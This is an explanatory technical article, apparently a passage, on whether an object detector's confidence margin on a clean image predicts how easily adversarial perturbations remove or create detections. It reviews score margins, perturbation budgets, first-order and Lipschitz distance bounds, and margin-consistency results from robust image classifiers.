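# Does a detection's confidence on a clean image predict how easily an adversarial perturbation changes it?

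## What are a detection's confidence margin and its fragility?

An object detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians, and surveillance systems use them to spot intruders. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, computed to make a model err, and it can be too faint for a person to notice. It can make a detector miss a pedestrian or put a box around nothing.

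Detectors keep only the boxes whose score reaches a threshold. Boxes that barely reach it are presumably the easiest for a small perturbation to remove, and boxes that just miss it are presumably the easiest to turn into false detections. Testing this requires defining how close a score is to the threshold (the confidence margin) and how easily a perturbation changes the detection (its fragility), and neither definition is straightforward. Most of the relevant measurements also come from image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slower progress on detectors to the complexity of the task and the lack of a standard way to evaluate it.

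### One image through a detector

Given a street photograph of a nearby pedestrian, a distant pedestrian and a bollard, a detector first produces many candidate boxes, as *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes. Each box has a centre, a width and a height, an objectness probability (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a probability for each class the detector can predict. Many detectors get these candidates by laying grids of several resolutions over the image and assigning each object to the grid cell that contains its centre. In YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of fast detectors, the confidence score is typically the objectness probability multiplied by the class probability.

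Two filters shorten the list of candidates. Confidence thresholding drops every candidate whose score falls below the threshold t. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates. Within each class, it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, two squares of 100 by 100 pixels, one of them 50 pixels to the right of the other, share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third.

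The table gives five candidates for the class "person" in the street photograph, with invented scores. The threshold t is 0.30, and non-maximum suppression deletes any box whose IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds 0.5.

| Box | Position | Objectness × class = score | Outcome | Score minus t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | near pedestrian | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | reported | +0.42 |
| B | near pedestrian, slightly off | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 | duplicate of A, deleted | +0.30 |
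| C | far pedestrian | 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34 | reported | +0.04 |
| D | bollard | 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27 | below t | −0.03 |
| E | near pedestrian, too tall | 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28 | below t | −0.02 |

The detector reports A and C. To judge whether they are right, researchers again use IoU, this time to compare them with boxes drawn by human annotators. The IoU required for a match varies between studies. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, require 0.3, while Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, require 0.5. If an attack shifts a 100-pixel square box 50 pixels sideways from the annotated box without changing its score, the detection would therefore count as a miss at 0.5 but still match at 0.3.

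Detectors compute their confidence scores in different ways. One-stage models such as YOLO and SSD predict boxes and classes in a single pass; SSD has no separate objectness score and treats "background" as one more class. Two-stage models such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object, then classify each region and refine its box. Transformer detectors such as DETR predict a set of boxes directly and, according to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), don't use non-maximum suppression. All three designs give each final box a confidence that a user can threshold, so each has a margin. The margin covers less of the process in a two-stage model, because an attacker can also disrupt the region proposals, and the final score on the clean image doesn't show how close a region came to being dropped at that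 stage.

### The score margin

A candidate's score margin is the distance between the threshold t and its score on the clean image (the image before any adversarial change). Box C's score is 0.04 above t, and box D's is 0.03 below. Xu and colleagues, who study attacks that hide pedestrians from a YOLOv8 detector, instead subtract the logarithm of t from the logarithm of the score, which gives about 0.88 for A and 0.13 for C. The margin could also be measured in logits, the raw outputs that a sigmoid function maps to the range from 0 to 1.

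The choice of scale cannot change the order of one detector's reported detections at one threshold, because all these scales rise together. It can change which of two scores on opposite sides of the threshold is farther from it. Scores of 0.35 and 0.25 are equally far from a threshold of 0.30 on the plain scale, but on the logarithmic scale 0.25 is farther away (0.18 against 0.15). The logit scale also separates scores near 1 that are almost equal, such as 0.98 and 0.999, whose logits are 3.9 and 6.9.

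Each candidate box has its own margin, and one object often has several candidates. If an attack pushes A below 0.30 and leaves B unchanged, non-maximum suppression no longer removes B in favor of A, so the near pedestrian is still detected. Xu and colleagues call this detection regeneration. They count a person as hidden only if no person box matching that person remains after the complete pipeline. The margin of the reported box alone can therefore understate what an attacker has to do.

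Box E is below the threshold t and closer to it than any other candidate in the table, but raising its score slightly above t doesn't change the output, because non-maximum suppression deletes it in favour of A. Raising D above t, by contrast, would create a false detection. A low-scoring candidate may also sit on a real object that the detector missed, and raising its score would correct the output. Any test of the guess about near-miss boxes has to exclude both suppressed candidates and those on missed objects, or it will mix harmless candidates with ones that could become false detections.

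Classifiers have a different margin. A classifier produces one logit per class and picks the highest, so *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines the logit margin as the largest logit minus the second largest. Changing the image can change the runner-up's logit, but not t, which the user sets. An attacker can change a classifier's decision by raising a rival class's logit without lowering the original's. In a detector that gives each class its own sigmoid score, raising "bicycle" does not by itself remove a "person" box.

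Two predictions from the same classifier can also have equal confidence but different logit margins. Softmax, the function that turns a classifier's logits into probabilities, might give the first choice 0.50 and the second 0.49, for a logit margin of 0.02. If the first choice gets 0.50 and ten other classes share the rest equally, the confidence is the same but the logit margin is 2.3. A finding about logit margins in classifiers is therefore at best indirect evidence about score margins in detectors.

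### Attack goals and budgets

Suppression, also called "vanishing" or "hiding", makes a correct detection disappear. Fabrication makes the detector report an object that is not there, and mislabelling keeps the box but changes its class. *TOG* (2020), a paper on attacks against real-time detectors, shows all three on the detector SSD300, using one photograph of a person riding a bicycle. Under suppression, SSD300 found neither the person nor the bicycle. Under fabrication, it returned many badly placed boxes, all with high confidence. Under mislabelling, it reported a dog on a horse and, with a different target label, two buses at 95% confidence or more. An attack can therefore raise a false box's score well above the threshold t, so one can infer little about the box's original score from its final one.

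A mislabelling attack needs an object that the detector has already found. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) criticizes earlier targeted attacks because they could not act on an image in which the detector had found nothing, whereas a fabrication attack can.

Success rates for these goals do not all have the same denominator. For suppression, Chow and colleagues compute the share of boxes detected on clean images that no box on the perturbed image still covers. They ignore labels here, so a box that survives with the wrong class does not count as suppressed. For mislabelling, they compute the share of clean boxes that reappear in the same place with the attacker's label. For fabrication, they compute the share of images in which the detector reports more boxes than it did on the clean version, so an image that loses one true box and gains one false box does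 not count. Even a fabrication rate of 100% does not show which candidates rose above the threshold, and a test of the margin requires that information.

The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. Winter and colleagues explain that its most common form is a cap on the change to any single pixel value, which papers call the L∞ norm. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a cap of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. Chow and colleagues report the same cap for their own attack as a decimal, 0.031.

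Xu and colleagues instead cap the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, at 2.0. The two kinds of cap do not convert neatly. In a 640 by 640 colour image with values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 35. An L2 cap of 2.0 allows an even change of less than 0.5/255 per value, although an attacker may concentrate the change on a few pixels. Li and Shafto let the attacker alter only the pixels inside another object's box, away from the target. In their main experiment, the attacker may alter those pixels as much as the image format allows. They repeated the runs with a cap of 0.05, nearly 13/255, and found slightly lower success and the same trends.

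These results come from gradient attacks. A loss measures how far the detector's output is from a desired output, and its gradient gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss fastest. The attack repeatedly takes a small step that raises or lowers the loss, depending on its goal, and reduces any change that exceeds the budget. Chow and colleagues' suppression attack lowers the loss for the answer "no objects here", and their fabrication attack raises the same loss, so the two formulas differ by a single sign. Attacks of this type need full access to the model, and a harmful perturbation may exist even if the attack fails to find one.

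### Two ways to measure fragility

Researchers can look for the smallest perturbation that changes one output, or they can fix a budget and count how many outputs change.

Ngnawé and colleagues define the input margin of a classifier with prediction ŷ(x) on image x as the size of the smallest perturbation δ for which ŷ(x + δ) differs from ŷ(x). For a detector, the natural version is the size of the smallest δ that removes a given detection or gets a given candidate reported. Nobody can compute this margin exactly for deep networks in general, so researchers use an attack to search for the nearest image with a changed output and record its distance from the original. That distance is an upper bound on the margin, because a better attack might find a closer image.

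An attack with a fixed budget ε either changes a detection or does not, so the result is the share of detections changed. This share is the fraction of input margins no larger than ε. The margins therefore give the share for any budget, but a share is not enough to recover the margins. Ngnawé and colleagues used this relation to check their distance estimates on small-image classifiers. They compared the share of correctly classified images with an estimated margin above 8/255 against the share that survived AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, at the same budget. Averaged over models, the two shares differed by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the distance estimates are sound at that budget. No comparable check exists for the detector studies by Chow and colleagues or by Li and Shafto, which report success rates.

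The share of detections that fail at a fixed budget is the same whether a detection fails at 1/255 or only at the full 8/255. It also can't be used to rank detections when the budget is so large that almost all of them fail. Chow and colleagues ran ten steps of an attack that tries to cause any error, capped at 0.031, against YOLOv3 on the PASCAL VOC images. Mean average precision, the standard accuracy measure for detectors, fell from 83.43% to 0.56%. With so few detections surviving, a study at that budget could find no effect of the confidence margin even if the confidence margin ranked the input margins perfectly. The share also depends on the number of attack steps. Li and Shafto varied the steps from 10 to 200, and for suppression on YOLOv3 each doubling multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4.

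An image's input margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the output, doesn't measure how common such perturbations are. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that two images can have the same input margin while one has far more harmful perturbations around it. They add that input margins may mean little in a model with no robustness, since every image is then close to a changed output. For this reason they worked with classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on perturbed images so that the model learns to resist them. Ordinary detectors have had no such training, which is a reason for caution about applying the classifier results to them.

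Xu and colleagues count the attack steps until the first success, up to 500, rather than measuring either of these. They state that they aim to capture the attacker's effort, not the size of the perturbation. An attack succeeds once any pedestrian in the image goes undetected, so they score each image by the pedestrian with the smallest estimated distance to the threshold. Effort and perturbation size probably increase together when every step is small, but an attack can take many steps even when a small perturbation would be enough, because the search can follow an indirect path.

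### Reading the statistics

Logistic regression fits a curve to yes-or-no outcomes. If p is the probability that an attack succeeds and c is the clean confidence of the target, the model is log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·c, and researchers report the coefficient b. A negative b means that more confident detections are harder to change. Since c runs only from 0 to 1, it is easier to interpret b in steps of 0.1, each of which multiplies the odds p / (1 − p) by e^(0.1b). Li and Shafto obtained b = −3.06 for suppression on the detector RetinaNet, so an extra 0.1 of confidence multiplies the odds of success by about 0.74. That lowers a 50% chance of success to about 42%.

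A significant coefficient shows that a trend exists, but even a weak trend can be significant in samples as large as Li and Shafto's, which had 4,000 images for each combination of detector, attack and step count. Confidence may still be a poor predictor of how easily a perturbation changes any single detection.

The Kendall rank correlation measures how closely the score margin and the input margin agree in how they order detections. It is the number of pairs of detections that the two margins put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four detections make six pairs, so if five agree and one disagrees, the correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A value of 0.7 means that about 85% of pairs agree, if there are no ties. Ngnawé and colleagues use it to test for margin consistency, the property that the logit margin puts images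 in the same order as the input margin. Xu and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which usually gives a larger number on the same data, so the two papers' values are not directly comparable.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs a yes-or-no label, so a detection is labelled fragile if an attack within a chosen budget ε changes it and robust otherwise. When the margin is the score, AUROC is the probability that a random fragile detection has a smaller margin than a random robust one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Changing ε changes the labels and therefore the AUROC, which is undefined if the attack changes every detection, because no robust ones are left to compare. Even when the AUROC is high, a cut-off that catches nearly every fragile detection can raise many false alarms. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore also report the share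 of robust images that are falsely flagged when the cut-off catches 95% of the fragile ones.

### Fragile detections and fragile detectors

Confidence can be strongly related to which of a detector's boxes are fragile even when that detector is harder to attack overall than another. In Li and Shafto's results, the coefficient relating confidence to suppression was larger in magnitude within RetinaNet (−3.06, as above) than within YOLOv3 (−0.77). Yet YOLOv3 was much easier to attack. In a separate regression comparing the models at 200 steps, the odds of suppressing a target on RetinaNet were less than a fifth of those on YOLOv3. The slope measures how much the odds of suppression vary with confidence within one detector, not how easy that detector is to attack overall. The slopes are also hard to compare directly, because a detector whose scores fall in a narrow band will have a steeper slope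 for the same amount of separation.

Comparisons between detectors use other measures. Nguyen and colleagues list accuracy on attacked images, the difference in that accuracy between two models, and a version adjusted for each model's accuracy on clean images. None of these uses the score of an individual box. They are also valid only when both detectors have faced the same test. Winter and colleagues say published attacks rarely allow this, because they differ in datasets, success measures and how they limit the perturbation.

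Raw margins are not directly comparable between models. Doubling every logit of a classifier doubles every logit margin without changing any decision or input margin. How closely a score of 0.6 on one detector corresponds to 0.6 on another depends on calibration, so a model with larger margins throughout may just have scores on a larger scale.

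## Why would a small margin mean that a small perturbation is enough?

A perturbation removes a reported detection by pushing its score below the threshold t. The size it needs depends on the score margin, which is how far the score has to fall, and on how fast the score falls as the pixels change. That rate depends on how the network behaves around the particular image, and a detector's output doesn't include it. Ranking detections by margin therefore ranks them by how easily they can be removed only if their scores fall at roughly similar rates.

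### The first-order estimate

A score s strictly between 0 and 1 has the logit z = log(s / (1 − s)), and the threshold t has the logit b = log(t / (1 − t)). A detector reports a candidate when z is at least b, so the score margin in logits is m = z − b.

For a small perturbation δ, a straight line approximates the change in the logit:

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + g·δ

Here g is the gradient, a list with one number per pixel value that gives how fast the logit rises as that value rises. The attacker needs g·δ to reach −m and wants the smallest δ that does it. If the budget caps the change to each pixel value at ε, the best choice is to move every value by the full ε, downwards where g is positive and upwards where it is negative. The logit then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values in g, written ‖g‖₁. Setting that fall equal to m gives

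ε ≈ m / ‖g‖₁

If the budget limits the L2 norm instead, the best perturbation points opposite to g, and the estimate is m / ‖g‖₂. In general, if the perturbation is measured in the p-norm, the gradient is measured in the dual norm, which is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. "Slope" below means this dual norm of the gradient.

The slope can be large even if no single pixel matters much, because the attacker can change all the pixels at once. A 640 by 640 colour image has about 1.2 million values, so a slope of 200 under a per-pixel cap needs an average sensitivity of only 0.00016 per value.

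The same estimate covers a candidate just below the threshold, except that the attacker has to raise the logit by the margin. Either way, it applies to only one candidate box. To hide an object without moving its boxes, a single perturbation has to keep every matching candidate below t, so it must be at least as large as the largest distance among them.

For a classifier, whose decision depends on two logits, *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) estimates the distance to the boundary between two classes by replacing the curved boundary with a tangent plane. The distance is then about the logit margin, z₁ − z₂, divided by the norm of the difference between the two gradients, g₁ − g₂. Two logits with large gradients can still be hard to attack if those gradients are similar, because a small perturbation then changes both logits by similar amounts.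 A detector's threshold doesn't change with the image, so for a sigmoid score only one gradient matters.

The runner-up class may not be the nearest one. Suppose the second-placed class trails the top class by 1 logit and the gap closes at a slope of 50, while the third-placed class trails by 2 logits and its gap closes at a slope of 200. The estimated distances are 0.02 and 0.01, so the third class is the easier target. The logit margin doesn't show this because it depends only on the gap to the runner-up.

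In detectors that score boxes with a softmax, such as SSD, the logit of a class's score equals the class's own logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits, including the background's. An attacker can therefore remove a person's box by raising the background logit as well as by lowering the person logit. The estimate still works if m and g are computed from this combined logit. Where a YOLO model multiplies objectness by class probability, the attacker can lower either factor.

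### How good is the straight line?

The estimate assumes that the slope at x stays the same all the way to the threshold. *Neural Expansion* (2026) includes the error from this assumption in its formula for the distance to a classifier's boundary along a fixed direction. Its lower bound on that distance has the logit margin minus a remainder in the numerator. The remainder is the part of the logits' change that a straight line misses. Once it is as large as the margin, the formula gives no minimum distance. A narrow margin usually means a short step and a small remainder, so the estimate should be most accurate for detections that only just clear the threshold.

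The relevant measurements come from small classifiers. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, using 200 wavelet coefficients per image as input instead of pixels. For each image, they searched for the nearest point at which the network gave both classes equal probability, then compared the distance to that point with the first-order estimate. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away. The network's output must have changed more slowly along the way than its initial slope implied.

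The gradient's direction was more useful than its length. Following that direction until the decision changed gave a distance that averaged 1.06 times the true one. For 7% of the images, though, the path left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary, because the first-order estimate ignores the limits on pixel values.

*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) reports a more favourable result for networks of ReLU units, which are linear on either side of zero. It follows the gradient from 200 test points between the decision boundaries of two functions. The linear prediction was typically accurate even for a network with 938 parameters, and more accurate for one with 6.4 million. But these networks took only 10 inputs, compared with more than a million for a photograph, and the test points were chosen because they were near a boundary,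 where linear prediction is easiest.

Errors of this kind do not necessarily change how the estimate ranks images. If the estimate were always too small by a factor that grew steadily with distance, it would still put images in the right order. The ranking fails only if images at similar distances have very different errors.

### Two detections with invented slopes

For example, a detector with a threshold of 0.25 reports two detections, scoring 0.9 and 0.4. The threshold's logit is −1.10 and the scores' logits are 2.20 and −0.41, so the margins are about 3.30 and 0.69. The slopes in the table are invented, and the budget limits how much each pixel value can change.

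| Detection | Margin in logits | Slope | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores 0.4 | 0.69 | 200 | 0.9/255 |
| scores 0.9 | 3.30 | 200 | 4.2/255 |
| scores 0.9 | 3.30 | 951 | 0.9/255 |
| scores 0.9 | 3.30 | 2,000 | 0.4/255 |

If the two detections have equal slopes, the one scoring 0.9 withstands a perturbation about 4.8 times as large, because its margin is about 4.8 times as large. If its slope is more than about 4.8 times as steep as the other's, it is the easier one to remove.

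Image files store pixel values only in whole steps of 1/255, so an experiment on stored images can't distinguish the 0.4/255 detection from the 0.9/255 one. Both would fall at the smallest possible cap, 1/255.

### Logits or probabilities?

The same calculation on scores instead of logits goes wrong for confident detections. The sigmoid is steepest at a score of 0.5 and flattens towards 0 and 1, with slope s(1 − s) at score s. By the chain rule, a logit slope of 200 therefore becomes a score slope of 48 at 0.4, 18 at 0.9 and only 0.2 at 0.999. Dividing each score margin by its score slope gives distances of 0.8/255 and 9.2/255 for the first two detections, and the second is more than double the 4.2/255 from logits. For a detection scoring 0.999, the same division gives a change of about 3.7 to every pixel value, which is impossible because pixel values run from 0 to 1. The logit calculation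 gives about 10/255.

The sigmoid is nearly flat at a score of 0.999 but steepens as the score falls, so the slope at 0.999 does not hold all the way down to 0.25. Working in logits removes this source of curvature, although the network's own curvature remains. Classifiers have the same problem with softmax, so *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) computes its guarantees from the outputs before the softmax layer.

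*Dynamics to decision* (2026) includes a case that can be solved exactly. Two classes are equally common, and the examples of each form a round Gaussian cloud with the same spread. The logit of the correct probability is then a constant times the signed distance to the boundary, so dividing the logit by its slope gives that distance exactly at every point. The gradient of the probability has its largest norm on the boundary and shrinks with distance on both sides, even though the logit is equally steep everywhere.

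The margin alone doesn't measure distance to the decision boundary, whether it is computed from logits or softmax probabilities. Doubling a classifier's logits doubles its logit margins and pushes its softmax probabilities towards 0 and 1 without making any image harder to attack. The slopes of the logit margins double too, so the ratio of margin to slope is unchanged. Ngnawé and colleagues give the exact version of this ratio for a classifier's last layer, which is linear. The distance from an image's internal features to the boundary between classes i and j is the difference between the two logits divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Any factor that scales both the logits and the weight vectors cancels.

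With a detector, the threshold has to be rescaled along with the logits. Doubling the logits in the example turns the scores of 0.9 and 0.4 into 0.988 and 0.31, so a threshold of 0.25 must drop to 0.10 to report the same boxes. Both distances are then unchanged. If the user leaves t at 0.25, the doubled detector behaves like the original with its threshold raised to about 0.37, and the distances shrink to 3.5/255 and 0.2/255. They shrink because the effective threshold is higher, while the network's response to the pixels changes only by the factor of 2.

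### The Lipschitz inequality

The first-order estimate uses the slope at one point. A Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on the slope, and it turns the estimate into a guarantee. If L limits the slope of a detection's logit everywhere, then for every perturbation δ

|z(x + δ) − z(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖

To remove the detection, δ has to lower the logit by more than m, which requires L‖δ‖ to be more than m. So no perturbation smaller than m/L can remove it, whichever attack produced it. If no image had a slope above 1,000, removing the detection scoring 0.9 would take a perturbation larger than 3.30/1,000, or about 0.84/255. The same reasoning gives a minimum size for a perturbation that raises an unreported candidate above the threshold.

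When L limits the change in the whole vector of logits, the guaranteed distance for a two-class margin is smaller by an extra factor, because an attacker can lower the winning logit and raise its rival at once. Tsuzuku and colleagues show that under the L2 norm this distance is the logit margin divided by √2·L. The two logit changes together have a length of at most L‖δ‖, so their sizes add up to at most √2·L‖δ‖. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, gives the factor for any p-norm as 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor is 2 for a cap on the change to each pixel value, because each logit can then move by the full L‖δ‖, one down and one up. For a detection judged against a fixed threshold, only one score has to be bounded, so under the same cap its guaranteed distance is twice as large for the same margin and L.

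A limit on the slope that holds for every possible image gives a smaller guarantee than necessary, because it is set by the steepest place in the whole input space. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) instead limits the slope only within a radius R of the image. The paper writes the change in the gap between two logits as the sum of its slopes along the straight path from x to x + δ, then replaces each slope with the largest one inside the radius. The guaranteed distance is the margin divided by that largest slope, or R if R is smaller, since the limit doesn't apply outside the radius. R is chosen to make the guarantee as large as possible. For a linear classifier, the guaranteed distance is exactly the true one. In the paper's experiments, the local limits were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones.

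A usable L is hard to find. The method that takes little compute multiplies the limits of the individual layers, which assumes that the input change one layer stretches most is also the one every later layer stretches most. Tsuzuku and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier with ordinary training. Their computed L was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find, and the median guaranteed distance was 0.012 in the L2 norm, while the attack DeepFool needed a median of 0.97. The network's true L is somewhere between the largest gradient found and the computed limit, so the computed L may be less than 40 times too large. When they trained the network to keep its computed L small relative to its margins, the median guaranteed distance rose to 1.02.

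Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call numerical global bounds for standard pretrained networks "vacuous" in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. Brau and colleagues explain that a transformer's attention layer multiplies the input by itself, so no single constant limits the layer's slope over all inputs. Multiplying the layers' limits together therefore gives no finite bound for a detector such as DETR. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite constant over real images should exist in principle, but finding it would require another method.

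### Why a bound doesn't rank detections

Even with a valid L, a detection with a larger margin isn't necessarily harder to change. No perturbation smaller than m/L can change the detection, but the smallest one that does can exceed m/L by any amount, and that amount varies between images.

Ngnawé and colleagues make the point with two images, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is closer to the decision boundary. The Lipschitz condition requires each image's logit margin to be at most L times its input margin. Nothing in that condition stops x₁ from having the larger logit margin. For instance, with L = 1,000:

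| Image | Margin in logits | Guaranteed minimum distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3.30 | 0.84/255 | 1/255 |
| x₂ | 0.69 | 0.18/255 | 3/255 |

Both rows satisfy the inequality, yet the image with the larger margin is three times easier to change. Training that penalizes steepness might give a network a small L, which raises the guaranteed distances, but a small margin still wouldn't imply that a small perturbation is enough.

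*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) takes the same idea to its limit with a hand-built classifier. The first logit is A minus n times the distance moved in one chosen direction, and the second logit is always 0. At the starting point the margin is A and the slope is n, and both can be arbitrarily large. The decision boundary is at a distance of A/n, so fixing A and raising n brings it as close as desired. With A = 10 and n = 10,000, the softmax confidence at the starting point is above 99.99%, but the decision boundary is only 0.001 away. The paper's theorem is only that a large margin and a steep slope can coexist, and a steep slope alone does not put the boundary close.

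This proves that such a function exists, but it doesn't show how often a trained network behaves like that. Asante and colleagues have some indirect evidence that margins miss something. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on perturbed versions of only 20% of the images in each batch and compared ways of choosing that 20%. Choosing by logit margin gave 31.9% accuracy under attack, no better than choosing at random (32.0%). Choosing the images whose logits changed most, relative to the change in the image, after a flip, crop or partial erasure gave 38.5%. The experiment tests which images are worth training on, not which images are fragile, so it supports the argument only weakly.

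Ranking detections by how hard they are to change also requires an upper bound on the distance. Suppose that from every image the attacker can find a path along which the logit falls at a rate of at least ℓ until it crosses the threshold. Then the true distance is between m/L and m/ℓ. One detection is certain to be harder to change than another if its margin is more than L/ℓ times as large, because its minimum distance then exceeds the other's maximum. For the detections scoring 0.9 and 0.4, ℓ = 200 and L = 900 would guarantee the order, but ℓ = 200 and L = 1,000 would not.

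### The assumption about slopes

In the ideal case, the network's slope is the same everywhere. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers whose score has a gradient of length exactly 1 near the boundary, so the score equals the distance to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues propose a looser condition for ordinary classifiers. They hypothesize that the layers before the last one stretch distances by about the same factor for every image, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. Correlations in robust classifiers between the distance to the boundary in pixels, the distance in features and the logit margin support this hypothesis.

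If one linear layer in a detector produces the logit for "person", their last-layer formula has the same weight vector in the denominator for every candidate that passes through that layer. Each candidate's margin is then proportional to its distance from the threshold in feature space, and any difference in slope between two such candidates must arise earlier in the network. But candidates from grids of different resolutions usually pass through different final layers, so a near and a far pedestrian may also differ in slope there. This is an inference from the formula, and the measurements behind the hypothesis are on classifiers.

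The margin can be informative even when slopes differ. The distance is roughly the margin divided by the slope, so the detection with the larger margin also has the larger distance unless its slope is greater by an even larger factor. With t = 0.25, scores of 0.90 and 0.30 have margins in a ratio of about 13 to 1, so the slope for the first would have to be more than about 13 times as steep to reverse their order. Scores of 0.34 and 0.30 have margins in a ratio of only 1.7 to 1, so a much smaller difference in slope could reverse them. The margin should therefore separate very confident detections from marginal ones better than it ranks the marginal ones.

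How well margin predicts fragility also depends on whether it is related to slope. If steeper detections tended to have larger margins, the two would partly cancel, and if slope were exactly proportional to margin, every detection would take the same size of perturbation to change. If confident detections tended to be flatter, margin would rank detections well by fragility even if slopes varied a great deal. If slope and margin are unrelated, the prediction that small-margin detections are the fragile ones requires slopes to vary less across detections, in ratio, than margins do.

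## Does the margin pick out fragile images in classifiers?

The margin mostly does pick out fragile images in adversarially trained classifiers. Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 of them on small photographs, and in 30 the logit margin separated fragile images from robust ones well, though with false alarms. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary classifiers, because attacks at the usual budgets change the prediction on almost every image and leave few robust ones to separate. All the measurements in this section come from classifiers, and ordinary detectors are more like ordinary classifiers than adversarially trained ones.

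The idea that confidence and distance to the decision boundary give the same information is older than these tests. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) concerns an attacker who wants to know whether an image was in a model's training set but sees only the model's predicted label. In a linear model with two classes, the distance from an image to the decision boundary is the logit divided by the length of the weight vector, so distance and confidence rank images in the same order. The attacker can therefore measure the distance with repeated queries and use it in place of the missing confidence score. The authors conjectured that the relationship would persist in deep networks. Ngnawé and colleagues want to do the reverse and use the logit margin in place of the input margin, because a classifier computes its logit margin in a single pass, while finding the input margin takes an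 attack on every image.

### What margin consistency requires

A classifier is margin-consistent if the order of any two images by input margin is also their order by logit margin. With d_in for the input margin and d_out for the logit margin, the definition is that, for every pair of images x₁ and x₂,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

Only the order matters. The logit margin can be on any scale, and it doesn't have to be proportional to the distance.

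Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a perfect logit-margin cutoff exists at every budget if and only if this property holds. An image is fragile at budget ε if its input margin is at most ε, and a cutoff λ is perfect if the images with a logit margin of at most λ are exactly the fragile ones.

Consistency is sufficient for any finite set of images and any budget. The cutoff can be the logit margin of the fragile image with the largest input margin. The other fragile images have input margins no larger than that image's, so by consistency their logit margins are at or below the cutoff. Every robust image has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above the cutoff.

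Consistent ranking is necessary for a logit-margin cutoff to separate fragile images from robust ones. Suppose image a has a larger input margin than image b, but its logit margin is no larger. If the perturbation budget equals b's input margin, b is fragile and a is robust. Any cutoff high enough to flag b also flags a, so no cutoff separates them.

Four images with invented margins show how much damage one such pair does.

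| Image | Input margin | Logit margin, consistent model | Logit margin, inconsistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | 5/255 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| R | 9/255 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| S | 14/255 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

At a budget of 8/255, P and Q are fragile. In the consistent model, a cutoff of 1.5 flags both and nothing else. In the inconsistent model, the cutoff must be at least 2.0 to flag Q, so it also flags R. But in both models, a cutoff of 1.0 flags exactly the fragile images at a budget of 3/255, as does a cutoff of 2.5 at 10/255. The swapped pair causes an error only at budgets between 5/255 and 9/255, where one of the two images is fragile and the other is not.

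A classifier can therefore put many pairs of images in the wrong order and still separate fragile from robust images well at one particular budget. No real network is perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues report the Kendall correlation between the two margins to measure how close each model comes to perfect consistency, and the AUROC to measure how well the logit margin separates the images at a given budget.

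### Thirty-two robust classifiers

Most of the 32 classifiers came from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models. The authors trained the rest, all with the small ResNet-18 architecture, using five published training methods. Nineteen sort images into the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and thirteen into the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

For each model, they ran an attack called FAB (fast adaptive boundary) on all 10,000 test images. FAB searches for the nearest image that gets a different label, and they set no limit on the distance so that it would find one for every image. They called an image fragile if FAB changed no pixel value by more than 8/255. In an appendix, they repeated the test on ten CIFAR-10 models that resist perturbations in the L2 norm, with a budget of 0.5. They also repeated it on five models for ImageNet, a dataset of full-sized photographs, with a per-pixel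 budget of 4/255 and a sample of 1,000 images.

The table shows the range of results and lists the two exceptions separately. The last column shows the share of robust images that a cutoff wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the fragile ones.

| Models | Kendall correlation | AUROC | False alarms at 95% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
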